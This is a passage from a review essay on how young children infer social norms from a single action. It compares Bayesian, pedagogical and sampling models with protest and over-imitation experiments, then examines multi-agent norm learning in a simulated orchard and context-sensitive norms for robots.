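*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in Germany, each with 48 children aged 36 to 40 months. A child watched an adult take two objects out of a bag, laugh, and do something arbitrary with them, such as pushing one along with the other. The child then had a turn with the objects. Next, a puppet that had been "asleep" during the demonstration got much the same result in a different way. Each child did four such tasks, and the researchers counted the number in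 which the child corrected the puppet.

Each experiment had three conditions with 16 children in each. In the taught condition, the adult made eye contact and said "Look!" In the deliberate condition, a stranger at the next table performed the action for herself. In the accidental condition, the stranger made the same movement without looking and said "Oops!" In the second experiment the objects were junk, such as a damaged snail shell, and came out of a trash bag, so nothing suggested that they had a proper use.

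| Condition | Average protests out of 4, first experiment | Average protests out of 4, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Taught | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Deliberate | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Accidental | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, children protested more in the taught and deliberate conditions combined than in the accidental condition. The deliberate condition matters most for one-shot learning, but the evidence for it alone is weaker. Rough t-tests on the published averages, comparing it with the accidental condition, give p-values of about 0.08 and 0.06 for the two experiments separately and about 0.01 for the two combined. An earlier study by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) also found that young three-year-olds inferred a right way to perform a new action when nobody used words like "should".

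### What one arbitrary action can show

Suppose there are ten equally natural ways to move the object. The child thinks there is a 40% chance that a norm requires one of them but has no idea which, so each possible norm starts with a probability of 4%. An adult who follows a norm uses the required way, while an adult with no norm picks one of the ten ways at random.

When the adult deliberately uses one of the ten ways, the child can rule out the nine norms that require a different one. But the chance of seeing that particular way was one in ten whether or not a norm existed, so the child should still put the probability of a norm at 40%. That 40% now applies entirely to the norm requiring this way. An accidental movement rules out none of the norms, so it leaves the norm requiring this way at 4%. A model can therefore predict much more protest after deliberate actions than after accidents,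 even if the child learned nothing about whether a norm exists.

For the action to count as evidence of a norm, adults must be more likely to do something so pointless when it is the done thing. Suppose they are twice as likely to. If $\pi$ is the child's prior belief that a norm exists, then

$$\frac{P(\text{norm} \mid \text{action})}{P(\text{no norm} \mid \text{action})} = 2 \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

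This exceeds 1 only if $\pi$ is greater than 1/3, so a child who ends up thinking a norm is more likely than not must have started with a prior above 1/3. With a likelihood ratio of 20, as in the example of the shout in the courtyard, a prior of 5% would be enough. When the adult is visibly making up a use for junk from a trash bag, the ratio should be close to 1, and the prior would have to be nearly 1/2.

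Schmidt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They argue that the norm in the second experiment could only have come from the children, and they call this tendency to supply norms "promiscuous normativity".

The high prior may have come partly from the session. In a warm-up, the child saw an adult put a disk on a peg and then saw the puppet get it wrong. The final sample included only children who corrected or helped the puppet at least once. Schmidt and colleagues point out that if the warm-up had merely encouraged children to correct an incompetent puppet, they would have protested equally in every condition. But children may instead have learned that the adult's way was the right way in this room. That would raise $\pi$, and in the example above a higher $\pi$ increases protest much more after deliberate actions than after accidental ones. Repeating the study with a warm-up in which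 the puppet succeeds in its own way would show how much of the prior children had before the session.

### When an adult is teaching

A child can also draw a strong conclusion from one action without a high prior, by assuming that the adult chose it to be informative. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model this as pedagogical sampling. In a simple version, a teacher who knows that $h$ is true picks each example $d$ with a probability proportional to the belief in $h$ that it would give the learner:

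$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)$$

Suppose an adult can show a child either one way of moving a block or two. If only one way is allowed, the adult shows that one. If any way is allowed, an adult who isn't thinking about the child shows one way half the time and two ways half the time. The child is therefore twice as likely to see one way if only one way is allowed, so a child who starts at even odds and sees one way ends up believing with probability 1/3 that any way is allowed. Seeing two ways would make the child certain that any way is allowed.

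A teacher who knows that anything goes will therefore show just one way with a probability of only (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 1/4. If the child knows this, seeing a single way favours the norm by 4 to 1, so a prior above 20% is enough to make the norm more likely than not. In the full model, teacher and learner keep allowing for each other's reasoning until their choices and beliefs are consistent with each other. In this example each further round adds 2 to the ratio, so a child who completed the reasoning would be certain of the norm after one demonstration.

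Three-year-olds seem less sensitive to teaching than that. In *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) showed 48 children aged 3 to 3½ an adult performing actions such as pushing a block along a board with a paddle while saying "Now I'm daxing." Some children saw the adult teach the action, and others saw a stranger do it for herself. Five puppets then took turns doing it another way.

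Teaching made no difference to how children treated the first puppet. With the second, children in the teaching condition made an average of 0.42 protests containing words like "should" over the two tasks, compared with 0.13 in the other condition. If each condition had 24 children, that is about 10 protests in total compared with 3. Milder protests, such as "Take the thing!", were about equally common in both conditions (0.58 and 0.54). From the third puppet onwards there were no significant differences.

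A Bayesian learner can behave in this way. Suppose the child starts at even odds that there is a norm. A taught action multiplies those odds by 4, an untaught one multiplies them by 2, and each puppet that does something else divides them by 3.

| Belief in the norm | Before first puppet | Before second puppet | Before third puppet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 80% | 57% | 31% |
| Not taught | 67% | 40% | 18% |

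A child who protests whenever a norm seems more likely than not would correct the first puppet in both conditions, the second puppet only after teaching, and the third puppet in neither condition. However, children may also have stopped correcting the puppets because nobody listened to them. Every puppet slept through the demonstration, so a child could reasonably have thought the puppets were acting out of ignorance and kept believing in the norm.

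The 2016 experiments found no reliable difference between the taught and deliberate conditions, but they can't rule out a large one. Their confidence intervals are consistent with teaching having roughly tripled the rate of protest or cut it by about half. The deliberate condition used a stranger, so pedagogical sampling can't be the whole explanation unless children treat any adult who does something in front of them as a teacher.

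### When silence seems costlier than protest

A child may also protest while thinking that a norm probably doesn't exist. Let $b$ be the child's belief in the norm, $S$ the cost of staying silent if the norm exists, and $C$ the cost of protesting if it doesn't. Protesting is the better choice when $bS > (1-b)C$, which means

$$b > \frac{C}{S+C}$$

If staying silent about a violation seems four times as bad as protesting by mistake, the child should protest whenever they think a violation is more than 20% likely. Butler and colleagues suggest that a first mistaken protest does the child little harm, as long as the child drops it when others carry on anyway. They think a child who persisted would risk rebuke or rejection by other children.

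The following children, with invented figures, would all protest.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the action | Belief needed to protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High prior | 40% | 2 | 57% | 50% |
| Informative teacher | 25% | 4 | 57% | 50% |
| Cheap protest | 15% | 2 | 26% | 20% |

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the consequences of protesting while keeping the evidence the same. If the puppet bursts into tears when corrected, a child who protested because it had little downside should stop protesting, but should give the same answer as before when asked privately whether there is a right way to do it.

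*Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers an explanation that involves no belief in a norm: the child finds the puppet's unfamiliar action unpleasantly surprising and tries to restore the familiar one. By 18 to 36 months, some children have learned through reinforcement that "No!", "Stop!" and "must" are "pushy words" that change what others do. On this view, a child can say "must" without having a rule in mind. The accidental condition counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because children there saw the same movement and should have been just as surprised by the puppet's alternative. However, they may have paid less attention to the accident, or copied it less when their own turn came. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* proposes a good test, which is to make the puppet's "right" and "wrong" actions equally familiar.

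### Copying unnecessary steps

Over-imitation, the copying of unnecessary actions, looks like another sign that children readily infer norms. *‘Over-imitation’*, by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, reviews 54 studies, beginning with one by Horner and Whiten (2005). In that study, three- and four-year-olds and young chimpanzees watched an adult get a treat out of a puzzle box using both necessary and unnecessary steps. Both species tended to copy the unnecessary steps when the box was opaque. When it was transparent, the children still copied them but the chimpanzees left them out.

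Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) proposed that children were learning a norm. According to Hoehl and colleagues, most five-year-olds who had watched a sequence with a necessary and an unnecessary action said they planned to perform both. They could explain what the necessary action was for, but many who planned to perform the unnecessary one said they didn't know why, so they probably weren't confident that it had a physical effect. However, these children didn't say that the action was a rule either.

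According to the norm account, as Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) describe it, children understand that the step has no physical effect, but in some circumstances they regard it as an essential part of a larger conventional activity. The obvious alternative explanations are that children misunderstand the mechanism or that they copy to bond with the adult. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) tested the norm account against both alternatives and concluded in favour of norms.

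In model terms, the child weighs several reasons for copying at once. Let $p_c$ be the child's belief that the step is physically necessary, $V$ the value of the treat, $p_n$ the belief that a norm requires the step, $W$ the cost of breaking the norm, $A$ the pleasure of being like the adult, and $k$ the effort. The child should copy when

$$p_c V + p_n W + A > k$$

If the treat is worth 10 units and the effort of the extra step subtracts 0.5, a child who thinks there is only a 6% chance that the step is necessary should copy it, even with no belief in a norm and no wish to bond. A child this unsure could truthfully say "I don't know" when asked what the step does. The five-year-olds' answers are therefore evidence that they didn't firmly believe the step was necessary, but they may still have thought it might be.

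In some of the studies that Hoehl and colleagues review, children copied pointless steps that an adult performed after the treat was out, when $p_c$ should be close to zero. Other findings suggest that uncertainty about whether a step is needed does matter. In an experiment by Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), five-year-olds were alone and had been told not to do anything "silly and extra". They copied steps on a second container if a bridge connected it to the one with the treat, but their copying fell to baseline if the bridge was broken. A norm could apply just as well to a disconnected container, so a model based only on norms would not predict this difference.

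Whether children drop an unnecessary step also depends on who shows them that it is unnecessary. In another experiment in the review, five-year-olds learned the long method from a communicative adult and then saw a second adult get the treat by the short method. They switched to the short method if the second adult was also communicative, but kept performing the unnecessary steps if the second adult was not. Pedagogical sampling predicts a difference in this direction, since a demonstration meant for the child should carry more weight.

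Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Children’s Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, built a Bayesian model that predicts how much of a sequence children will copy. The model uses statistics about which actions lead to an outcome, along with whether the demonstrator is teaching. As it predicts, preschoolers copied the whole sequence more often from a knowledgeable teacher than from a naive demonstrator. The model's hypotheses are all about causes, so it produces over-imitation without any norm. A norm model should have to predict children's copying better than this one does, although this one doesn't explain the steps children copy after the treat is out.

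### What protest, imitation and answers measure

Protest depends on whether a child believes in a norm, notices the violation, has the words to object, and is willing to correct someone. Studies also count different behaviors as protest. Schmidt and colleagues included demonstrating the right way and complaining to the adult, whereas Butler and colleagues' main result covers only protests with normative vocabulary.

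Children's reluctance to speak greatly affects what their protest rates imply about their beliefs. In the first 2016 experiment, children protested on 28% of deliberate trials and 9.5% of accidental ones. If 9.5% is the rate at which children protest when they don't believe there is a norm, then the share of deliberate trials on which they did believe there was one depends on how often children with that belief protest.

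| Chance that a convinced child protests | Share of trials on which the child was convinced |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 35% | 74% |

The figure of 35% is plausible. *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions* reports that when 46 children aged three to six saw an adult commit a moral transgression, only 16 protested. Of the 30 who stayed silent, 17 looked uncomfortable, uneasy or angry. The same protest data could therefore mean either that children rarely infer a norm from one action or that they usually do.

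Imitation reflects all the costs and motives in the copying formula, and it varies with the setting. Children tend to copy more when an adult stays in the room, and less after hearing that some steps were silly. Hoehl and colleagues think experiments often inflate the rates, because children expect a playful session to have rules and want to do well. But over-imitation also occurs outside the laboratory. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high levels of it among children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment, and describes this as consistent with copying more or less everything. According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation*, such copying appears between 18 months and three years and increases into adulthood, so a model shouldn't treat it as a mistake that children outgrow.

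Direct questions seem to measure beliefs most closely, but young children may lack the words to express what they think. Preschoolers also tend to change their answer when an adult repeats a question, apparently because they assume the adult wanted a different answer. This is a problem for designs that ask people about an act before and after an event, as Radkani and colleagues did with adults, because a preschooler might change their answer even if they learned nothing from the event.

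### Acting on a sample from the posterior

The one-third calculation assumed that a child acts on whichever hypothesis is more probable. Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic models, learning algorithms, and response variability*, propose that children instead act on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. A child who gives a norm a probability of 25% would then act on it a quarter of the time. In work supporting this proposal, four-year-olds guessed the colour of a hidden chip drawn from a mixture, and the share of guesses for each colour roughly matched its share of the chips. If the children had acted on the more probable hypothesis, they would have guessed the more common colour every time.

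If children act on samples, the 2016 findings no longer require a prior above one third and are consistent with a considerably less "promiscuous" one. Suppose an action doubles the odds of a norm and children protest whenever they sample one. A prior of about 16% would then produce protest on 28% of trials, and a prior of about 11% would produce protest on 20%, the rate for junk.

Sampling could also explain why children's responses vary, but the simplest version doesn't fit the protest data. If every child had an independent 28% chance of protesting on each of four trials, the standard deviation of their scores would be about 0.90, but the actual figure was 1.45. Some children must have protested a lot and others hardly at all. They may have differed in their priors or in how shy they were. Or each child may have sampled a single belief, such as "adults here show me the right way", and kept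 it for the whole session.

Bonawitz and Denison's work includes a version that allows for this, called win-stay, lose-sample. A child keeps their current hypothesis while new evidence fits it, and tends to draw a new one when the evidence fits badly. With five puppets in a row, this version predicts that a child will protest for a while and then stop abruptly, and that teaching will delay the stop. A child whose belief weakened gradually might instead move from "You must do it like this" to gentler hints. Researchers can't distinguish these patterns using the average protest rate for each puppet, but they could using each child's sequence of responses.

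### Testing a model on children

A modeller should measure the prior in a separate group of the same age, to avoid asking any child the same question twice. These children would see the objects but no demonstration, and say whether people can use them any way they like or only in one way. They should have the same warm-up as the children in the main study, in case the warm-up changes the prior. A third group could see the puppet break a rule that an adult had explicitly stated. Their responses would show how often children protest when they are convinced there is a rule, a rate that was assumed in the earlier table.

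With those quantities fixed, the modeller can compare the full model with simpler ones. One would have a prior but learn nothing from the action, another would learn the same amount from teachers and strangers, a third would have no norm and respond only to unfamiliarity, and a fourth would predict the same chance of protest whatever the child has seen. As with the tray and littering data, correlations between predicted and observed averages would probably be high for several of these models. A better measure is the probability each model assigns to every child's responses in conditions not used for fitting.

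One such condition, based on the ten-ways example, would increase the number of obvious ways to move the object. Protest after a deliberate action should stay about the same, because the action identifies the one norm it could belong to. After an accident, the child has no such clue and divides the same prior probability among more possible norms, so protest should fall. It is not clear why an account based on surprise would predict this difference.

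The models need separate parameters for each age, since older children might protest more because they believe in norms more readily or because they talk more easily. The studies would also need about 190 children in each condition, instead of 16, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between taught and deliberate actions as large as the one in the first 2016 experiment. Giving each child more tasks would help only partly, because much of the variation is between children.

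Protest can't be used to measure norm understanding at every age. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* notes that prevailing accounts place the beginnings of norm understanding in the third year, which is also when children start to protest verbally. Studies of younger children would need another measure, such as looking time, which requires its own assumptions about how beliefs produce the response.

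### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

The example with five puppets shows why critics distrust this kind of model. The model's match to the results depends on dividing the odds by 3 for each non-conforming puppet, and the experiment gives no independent basis for that number. If the two groups of children had differed at the third puppet instead of the second, a modeller could have matched that result too, by dividing the odds by 1.7.

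*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) makes this charge against Bayesian modelling in general. It argues that modellers can adjust priors, likelihoods and the penalties for different responses after seeing the data, and that they seldom check whether a simple non-Bayesian rule would do as well. *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (Jones and Love, 2011) objects more to explaining behaviour as rational without considering the mental processes that produce it. Jones and Love compare Bayes' rule itself to counting votes, and they think the psychological content lies in the hypotheses and where they come from.

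Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* that critics confuse a framework with the models built in it. Experiments can refute a Bayesian model with particular assumptions, but not Bayesian modelling as a whole. They also deny that Bayesian modellers generally claim people are optimal.

The puppet example partly supports this reply. As long as a taught action is stronger evidence than an untaught one, no choice of divisor would make untaught children persist longer, so that result would have refuted the model. But the test wasn't demanding, because the model ruled out only the opposite result, and verbal theories of teaching make the same prediction. Jones and Love's point about hypotheses also seems right for norms. In the ten-ways example, the main modelling step was deciding that the child considers ten possible norms and gives them a combined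 probability of 40%, and the arithmetic was trivial. The sampling proposal partly answers their complaint about mental processes, because it describes how a child might turn a posterior into an action.

### Which models researchers have compared with children's data

Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) review recent research and conclude that young children quickly acquire and infer norms in various social contexts and enforce them. Few models of norm inference have been tested against this evidence.

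| Model | Data | What the model infers |
|---|---|---|
| Partington and colleagues | Children aged 5 to 8, and adults | Whom a rule binds |
| Buchsbaum and colleagues | Preschoolers | Which actions cause an outcome |
| Liu and colleagues | Ten-month-olds | How much an agent values a goal |
| Tan and Ong | Adults | Whether a norm or a wish explains an action |
| Radkani and colleagues | Adults | Wrongness of an act and the punisher's motives |
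| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Simulated agents | Which rules are in force |
| Scobee and Sastry | Simulated agents, and recordings of 16 people walking | Which places and actions are off limits |

Only the first row concerns children's judgments about rules. In that case, the size principle needed a different prior for each island. The models of infants and preschoolers infer causes and values, which a norm model could use as components.

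Nobody seems to have fitted a model with an explicit norm hypothesis to three-year-olds' protests after a single action, even in work from 2025 and 2026. The larger test of the punishment model used adults, and NormGym tests artificial agents. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* tested 120 children aged four to six, but on what they assume about acts that no rule covers.

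## Learning many norms at once among other agents

The children in the protest studies had to infer at most one norm at a time, from an action that took a few seconds. A real community has many norms, and some take a long time to fulfill. A single action may be evidence about several norms, and the people a newcomer watches may still be learning them too.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* describes a system for this harder problem. Some of the logical rules discussed earlier come from its simulated orchard, which combines several games from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent test worlds.

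### A game with added norms

A Markov game extends the Markov decision problem to several agents. They all act at each step, their combined actions determine the next state, and each agent collects its own reward. In the orchard, agents earn reward by eating apples, and every action reduces their reward by 0.01. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent therefore benefits when others leave apples on the trees and clean the river. Some land is marked as belonging to particular agents, and each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", but neither the boundaries nor the roles physically restrict what agents can do.

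A norm-augmented Markov game also gives each agent beliefs about norms and the violation costs described earlier. An agent's initial belief in a norm is the probability that the whole group will comply with it at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the time, where $\epsilon$ allows for some violations. This definition is convenient, but it defines a norm only by how regularly agents comply and leaves out whether they are obliged to.

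### Planning around norms

An agent that knows the norms switches between two ways of planning. Normally it collects apples and counts the penalty for a violation against each forbidden move. When an obligation is triggered, for example by a dirty river, it stops collecting apples and looks for the easiest way to fulfil the obligation without breaking any prohibitions. If it has several obligations, it deals with them in the order they arose. This division keeps planning manageable, but agents don't prepare for obligations that haven't started. For example, a farmer who will soon owe a cleaner some apples may wander to the far end of the orchard.

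An agent unsure of the norms should in principle consider every possible set of them. With 68 candidate norms, there are $2^{68}$ sets, or about $3 \times 10^{20}$. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use two shortcuts. With thresholding, an agent obeys every norm it considers at least 95% likely and ignores the rest. With sampling, it picks a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys that set for 10 or 15 steps, then picks again.

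### Learning from other agents' plans

To learn a norm $v$, an agent predicts what the others would do if they knew it. It calculates $Q^v(s,a)$, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ to an agent that obeys $v$, and turns these values into action probabilities $\pi(a \mid s,v)$ with the softmax rule. It then multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by the likelihood ratio $\pi(a \mid s,v)/\pi(a \mid s,\text{no norm})$, as in the cafeteria example.

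For example, suppose an agent standing next to somebody else's apple can eat it for a reward of 1 or walk on for a reward of 0. Without a norm, the softmax rule gives the agent a 27% chance of walking on. If a norm subtracts 1 from the reward for eating the apple, the options are equally good and the chance is 50%. Seeing an agent walk on therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by 1.86. With a prior of 0.05, the learner would need to see this ten times to become 95% sure of the norm.

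This calculation depends on the shared-norm assumption that the other agents all follow one set of norms and know it with certainty. Without it, the learner would have to infer which of the 68 norms each agent believes in. With three agents, that makes 204 unknowns, even before considering what the agents think of one another's beliefs. The assumption also lets the learner combine evidence from everyone it watches. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that the assumption may be false, because the other agents may be unsure of the norms too.

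Even with this assumption, the learner can't update the probabilities of $3 \times 10^{20}$ sets of norms, so it uses a mean-field approximation. This keeps a separate probability for each norm and updates it as though no other norm could be in force. It requires only 68 simple updates, but the learner never considers whether another norm already explains what it saw.

### How well the learner did

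In the main test, a learner joined three experienced agents for 300 steps. The experienced agents were certain of five norms, including a ban on taking apples where too few grew nearby and a duty for cleaners to clean a dirty river. All five were among the learner's 68 candidate norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran each condition 13 times and counted a norm as learned once the learner was at least 95% sure of it.

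They measured recall, the share of real norms that the learner accepted, and precision, the share of accepted norms that were real. The last two columns are estimates from those averages.

| Steps watched, five norms in force | Recall | Precision | Norms accepted | False norms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
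| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 13.0 | 8.8 |

By the end, the learner had typically found about four of the five norms, but it had also inferred about nine that didn't exist. More observation made this worse, adding about one false norm and hardly any real ones between steps 225 and 300.

With only one norm in force, the learner found it a little more than half the time (recall 0.57) and again accepted about nine false ones (precision 0.06). Precision was lower mainly because there were fewer real norms to find. Counting the norms the learner accepts when none are in force would be a useful control. The published recall and precision for that case are both zero, but the count can't be worked out from them because precision is zero however many false norms the learner accepts.

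### Where the errors come from

After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence that a farmer has a duty to pay a cleaner was only 0.4, probably because the farmer had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to pay. This average could also mean that the learner was nearly certain of the duty in some runs and dismissed it in others.

A learner can miss a duty that is hard to fulfil, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the learner expects a farmer to pay the cleaner on time 80% of the time if the duty exists and 10% if it doesn't, but chasing the cleaner is so hard that dutiful farmers succeed only 30% of the time. If a farmer pays on time in three of ten attempts, the evidence favours "no duty" by about 73 to 1, even though a farmer without the duty would be expected to pay only once. A learner that knew the true success rate would favour the duty by about 4.6 to 1.

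The opposite error is to infer a prohibition when agents avoid a situation for other reasons. The learner sometimes concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% polluted. Regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty, so nobody could break the supposed rule. Under the formal definition of belief in a norm, this rule would count as true, because the group complied with it 100% of the time.

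It is less clear how the learner found positive evidence for this rule, since it could not observe what agents do in a state that never occurs. The reason may be that the simulated planners look ahead. If everyone had to stand still in a filthy orchard, they would have an extra reason to clean the river early, so the learner may have counted cleaning as evidence for the ban. A learner that considered norms together would take into account that the duty to clean already explained the cleaning.

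The same weakness leads the learner to accept overlapping rules. Suppose rule A forbids taking apples from other agents' land, and rule B forbids this only where few apples grow nearby. Each rule has a prior probability of 0.05. The learner sees an agent leave an apple where few grow, which is four times as probable if A, B or both are in force than if neither is. It sees this happen five times. It then sees an agent take an apple from someone else's land where many grow. Rule A makes this a quarter as probable, while rule B doesn't affect its probability.

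| Evidence so far | A, updated separately | B, updated separately | A, considered with B | B, considered with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Five apples left where few grow | 98% | 98% | 51% | 51% |
| Then one taken where many grow | 93% | 98% | 21% | 79% |

After the first five events, a learner that considers the rules together assigns a 99% probability to at least one being in force, but doesn't favor either. Learning that one rule holds would make the other less likely, because the first would already explain the events. This effect is called explaining away. The mean-field learner can't represent it, so it assigns each rule a probability close to 100%.

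Even with a corrected update, a learner that obeyed only norms it considered more than 95% probable would obey neither rule after five events, despite being almost certain that taking an apple where few grow is forbidden. It would also need to plan using the total probability that an action breaks some norm.

The number of false norms a learner believes in doesn't measure how much harm they do. If A is in force, also believing in B makes no difference, because anyone who obeys A also obeys B. If only B is in force, believing in A makes the learner give up apples it was allowed to take. Groups in the orchard earned more reward and kept more of their fields productive when the five norms were in force, with cleaning duties apparently helping most. But three of the four agents already knew the norms, so the group's success is weak evidence of how much harm the learner's mistakes did.

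### Passing norms to new generations

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan next tested whether norms could outlast the agents who first knew them. There were six agents, two in each role, with staggered lifespans, and three of them knew the norms at the start. When an agent died, a new one with low belief in every norm took its place. All the agents used sampling to decide which norms to obey.

The ban on taking apples where few grew survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group eventually forgot every obligation, even with lifespans of 600 steps. New agents had fewer chances to learn obligations, because everyone could demonstrate a general ban but only one other agent shared their role and could demonstrate its duties.

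Sampling probably made this worse. An agent that is 70% sure of a ban obeys it about 70% of the time, but an agent equally sure of a duty that takes three sampling periods in a row completes it only 34% of the time, because it gives up as soon as it samples a set of norms without the duty. Observers who assume that everyone knows the norms will treat the abandoned job as evidence that there is no duty, so they become less sure of it and complete it less often themselves.

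The shared-norm assumption is harmful here. An observer who allowed for uncertainty could recognise a half-cleaned river as the work of someone who partly believed in the duty. One could test how much of the forgetting comes from interrupted jobs by lengthening the sampling periods or having agents finish any duty they start.

### How useless norms emerge

In another simulation, three agents began with no norms in force but often came to agree on some over 300 steps. Their average belief in these norms rose gradually, and then the geometric mean of their beliefs rose sharply. The geometric mean is high only when all the agents believe in a norm. If two agents give a norm a probability of 95% and the third gives it 5%, the ordinary average is 65% but the geometric mean is only 36%.

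Some of the norms that emerged were useful, such as a duty on egalitarians to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. Others were useless, including a ban on moving while facing east. The cleaning duty seems to have emerged in eight of the 13 runs and the ban on moving while facing east in six. (The published table gives these rates as 0.61% and 0.46%, which make sense only as fractions of 13 runs.)

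The sampling procedure helps explain where such norms come from. With 68 candidate norms at 5% each, an agent's first sample contains 3.4 norms on average and has a 97% chance of containing at least one. Agents therefore start out obeying rules that nobody else follows, and the others assume they are following local norms. A norm sampled by chance can then reinforce itself, as happened with Chen and colleagues' simulated drinkers.

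Nobody has to enforce these norms, because the agents comply to avoid a built-in penalty for violations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect more useful norms to emerge if agents are more strategic about which ones they obey. People also seem able to produce norms by passing information from one person to the next. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* reports five studies with 3,688 participants in which this process turned weak biases in how people teach and draw inferences into norms. In both cases, a shared norm may be better evidence about the learners than about any benefit to the group.

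### Is it really thousands of times faster?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their 300 steps with the millions that agents need to learn norms through reinforcement learning. But the figure of millions comes from other researchers' simulations, not from a reinforcement learner trained in the same orchard. The comparison also favours the learner that starts with a list of candidate rules, as with the visitor in the courtyard.

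The Bayesian learner starts with a list of 68 possible norms that includes the five real ones. There are about 10.4 million ways to choose five norms from that list, so 24 well-chosen yes/no questions would be enough to identify the real ones. The learner also has a reasonably accurate model of how the orchard works, can plan, and is built to obey the norms it learns.

The Bayesian learner can also see the full state of the orchard and everything the other agents do. A newcomer to a real community would miss much of this. If an observer has independent 50% chances of seeing a duty arise and seeing someone fulfil it, they will see both only a quarter of the time. If they see only the duty arise, they may wrongly conclude that nobody fulfilled it.

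Learning norms from fewer observations can still require a lot of computation. Evaluating 68 candidate norms for each of three agents over 300 steps requires about 61,000 likelihoods, each based on a plan. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge the longer running time and suggest combining the two approaches.

The comparison shows how much a learner can gain from knowing what rules look like and how other agents plan, but not that Bayesian updating would be thousands of times faster if both learners started with the same knowledge. A fairer test would give a reinforcement learner the same information about the orchard and the same planning skills. Another useful test would be to remove a real norm from the Bayesian learner's list and see what it accepts instead.

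### Relaxing the assumptions

Later work offers ways to avoid writing every hypothesis by hand. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to generate hypotheses about an agent's preferences and estimate how likely the agent's actions would be under each one. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* similarly uses a language model to supply parts of a probabilistic model for each situation, then uses the probabilistic model for inference. Neither method infers norms, but a norm learner could use the same approach to generate candidate rules that its designers hadn't thought of. With more candidates, a mean-field learner could also accept more false norms.

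Other researchers assume that agents share constraints but want different things. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, a learner sees 20 unlabelled routes across a six-by-six grid, half from a simulated expert who likes grass and half from one who likes rocks. It groups the routes by likely preference while inferring which squares are forbidden to both experts. It finds the forbidden water squares, but also marks as forbidden some ordinary squares that neither expert visited. The orchard learner made a similar mistake about the polluted river.

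A more cautious method is to assume that any unfamiliar behaviour is unsafe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Lindner et al. (2024) that limits a learner to weighted mixtures of what safe demonstrators did. This suits dangerous machinery better than social life, where a newcomer would have to avoid many harmless actions just because nobody had demonstrated them.

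The shared-norm assumption has been harder to drop. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) keeps it and also adjusts an agent's belief in a norm according to how well the norm appears to work. This adjustment could help a group settle on good norms, but it could mislead a newcomer, since a community may enforce a norm that works badly.

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) keeps each agent's beliefs about norms separate and learns them from what agents say. If Karli says not to share her medical records, the system can attribute that norm to her without assuming that everyone agrees. It still has to estimate whether she would object to her mother seeing her prescriptions. *Reading the Room* includes a method that estimates each community member's belief about a norm separately, but all the established members in its tests follow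 the same norm, so the tests can't show whether separate estimates help when members disagree.

People can often cope with disagreement if they can talk. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (Yu and Thompson, 2026), 674 pairs of participants chose spaces in a virtual car park. Choosing the same space was costly, while choosing different spaces of the same colour earned both people a discount. Each participant first learned a procedure that an earlier pair had devised, such as choosing the two cheapest spaces of a matching colour and taking turns with the cheaper one.

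When partners had learned different procedures and couldn't talk, the procedures tended to be lost or simplified. One common simplification dropped the turn-taking, so the same person always got the better space. When partners could chat halfway through the task, complex procedures survived much better, even if the partners had started with different ones. The orchard agents can't ask what someone is doing or agree on whose turn it is to clean the river. Letting them communicate might preserve obligations better than making them more accurate at interpreting each other's actions.

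## Teaching robots norms that depend on context

The simulated orchard had one set of norms, but a robot that works among people has to know when each rule applies. For example, people may talk in a café but should keep quiet in a library, and only a mug's owner may use it. The robot's designers can't solve this by programming in a longer list of rules, because norms can change as members join and leave a society, as Sarathy (2019) notes in *Learning Context-Sensitive Norms under Uncertainty*.

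A context is a condition attached to a norm. Adding a location, for example, changes "talking is forbidden" to "in the library, talking is forbidden". The condition can also be an activity, a relation such as who owns a mug, or the group the norm applies to, which participants had to infer in the island experiment.

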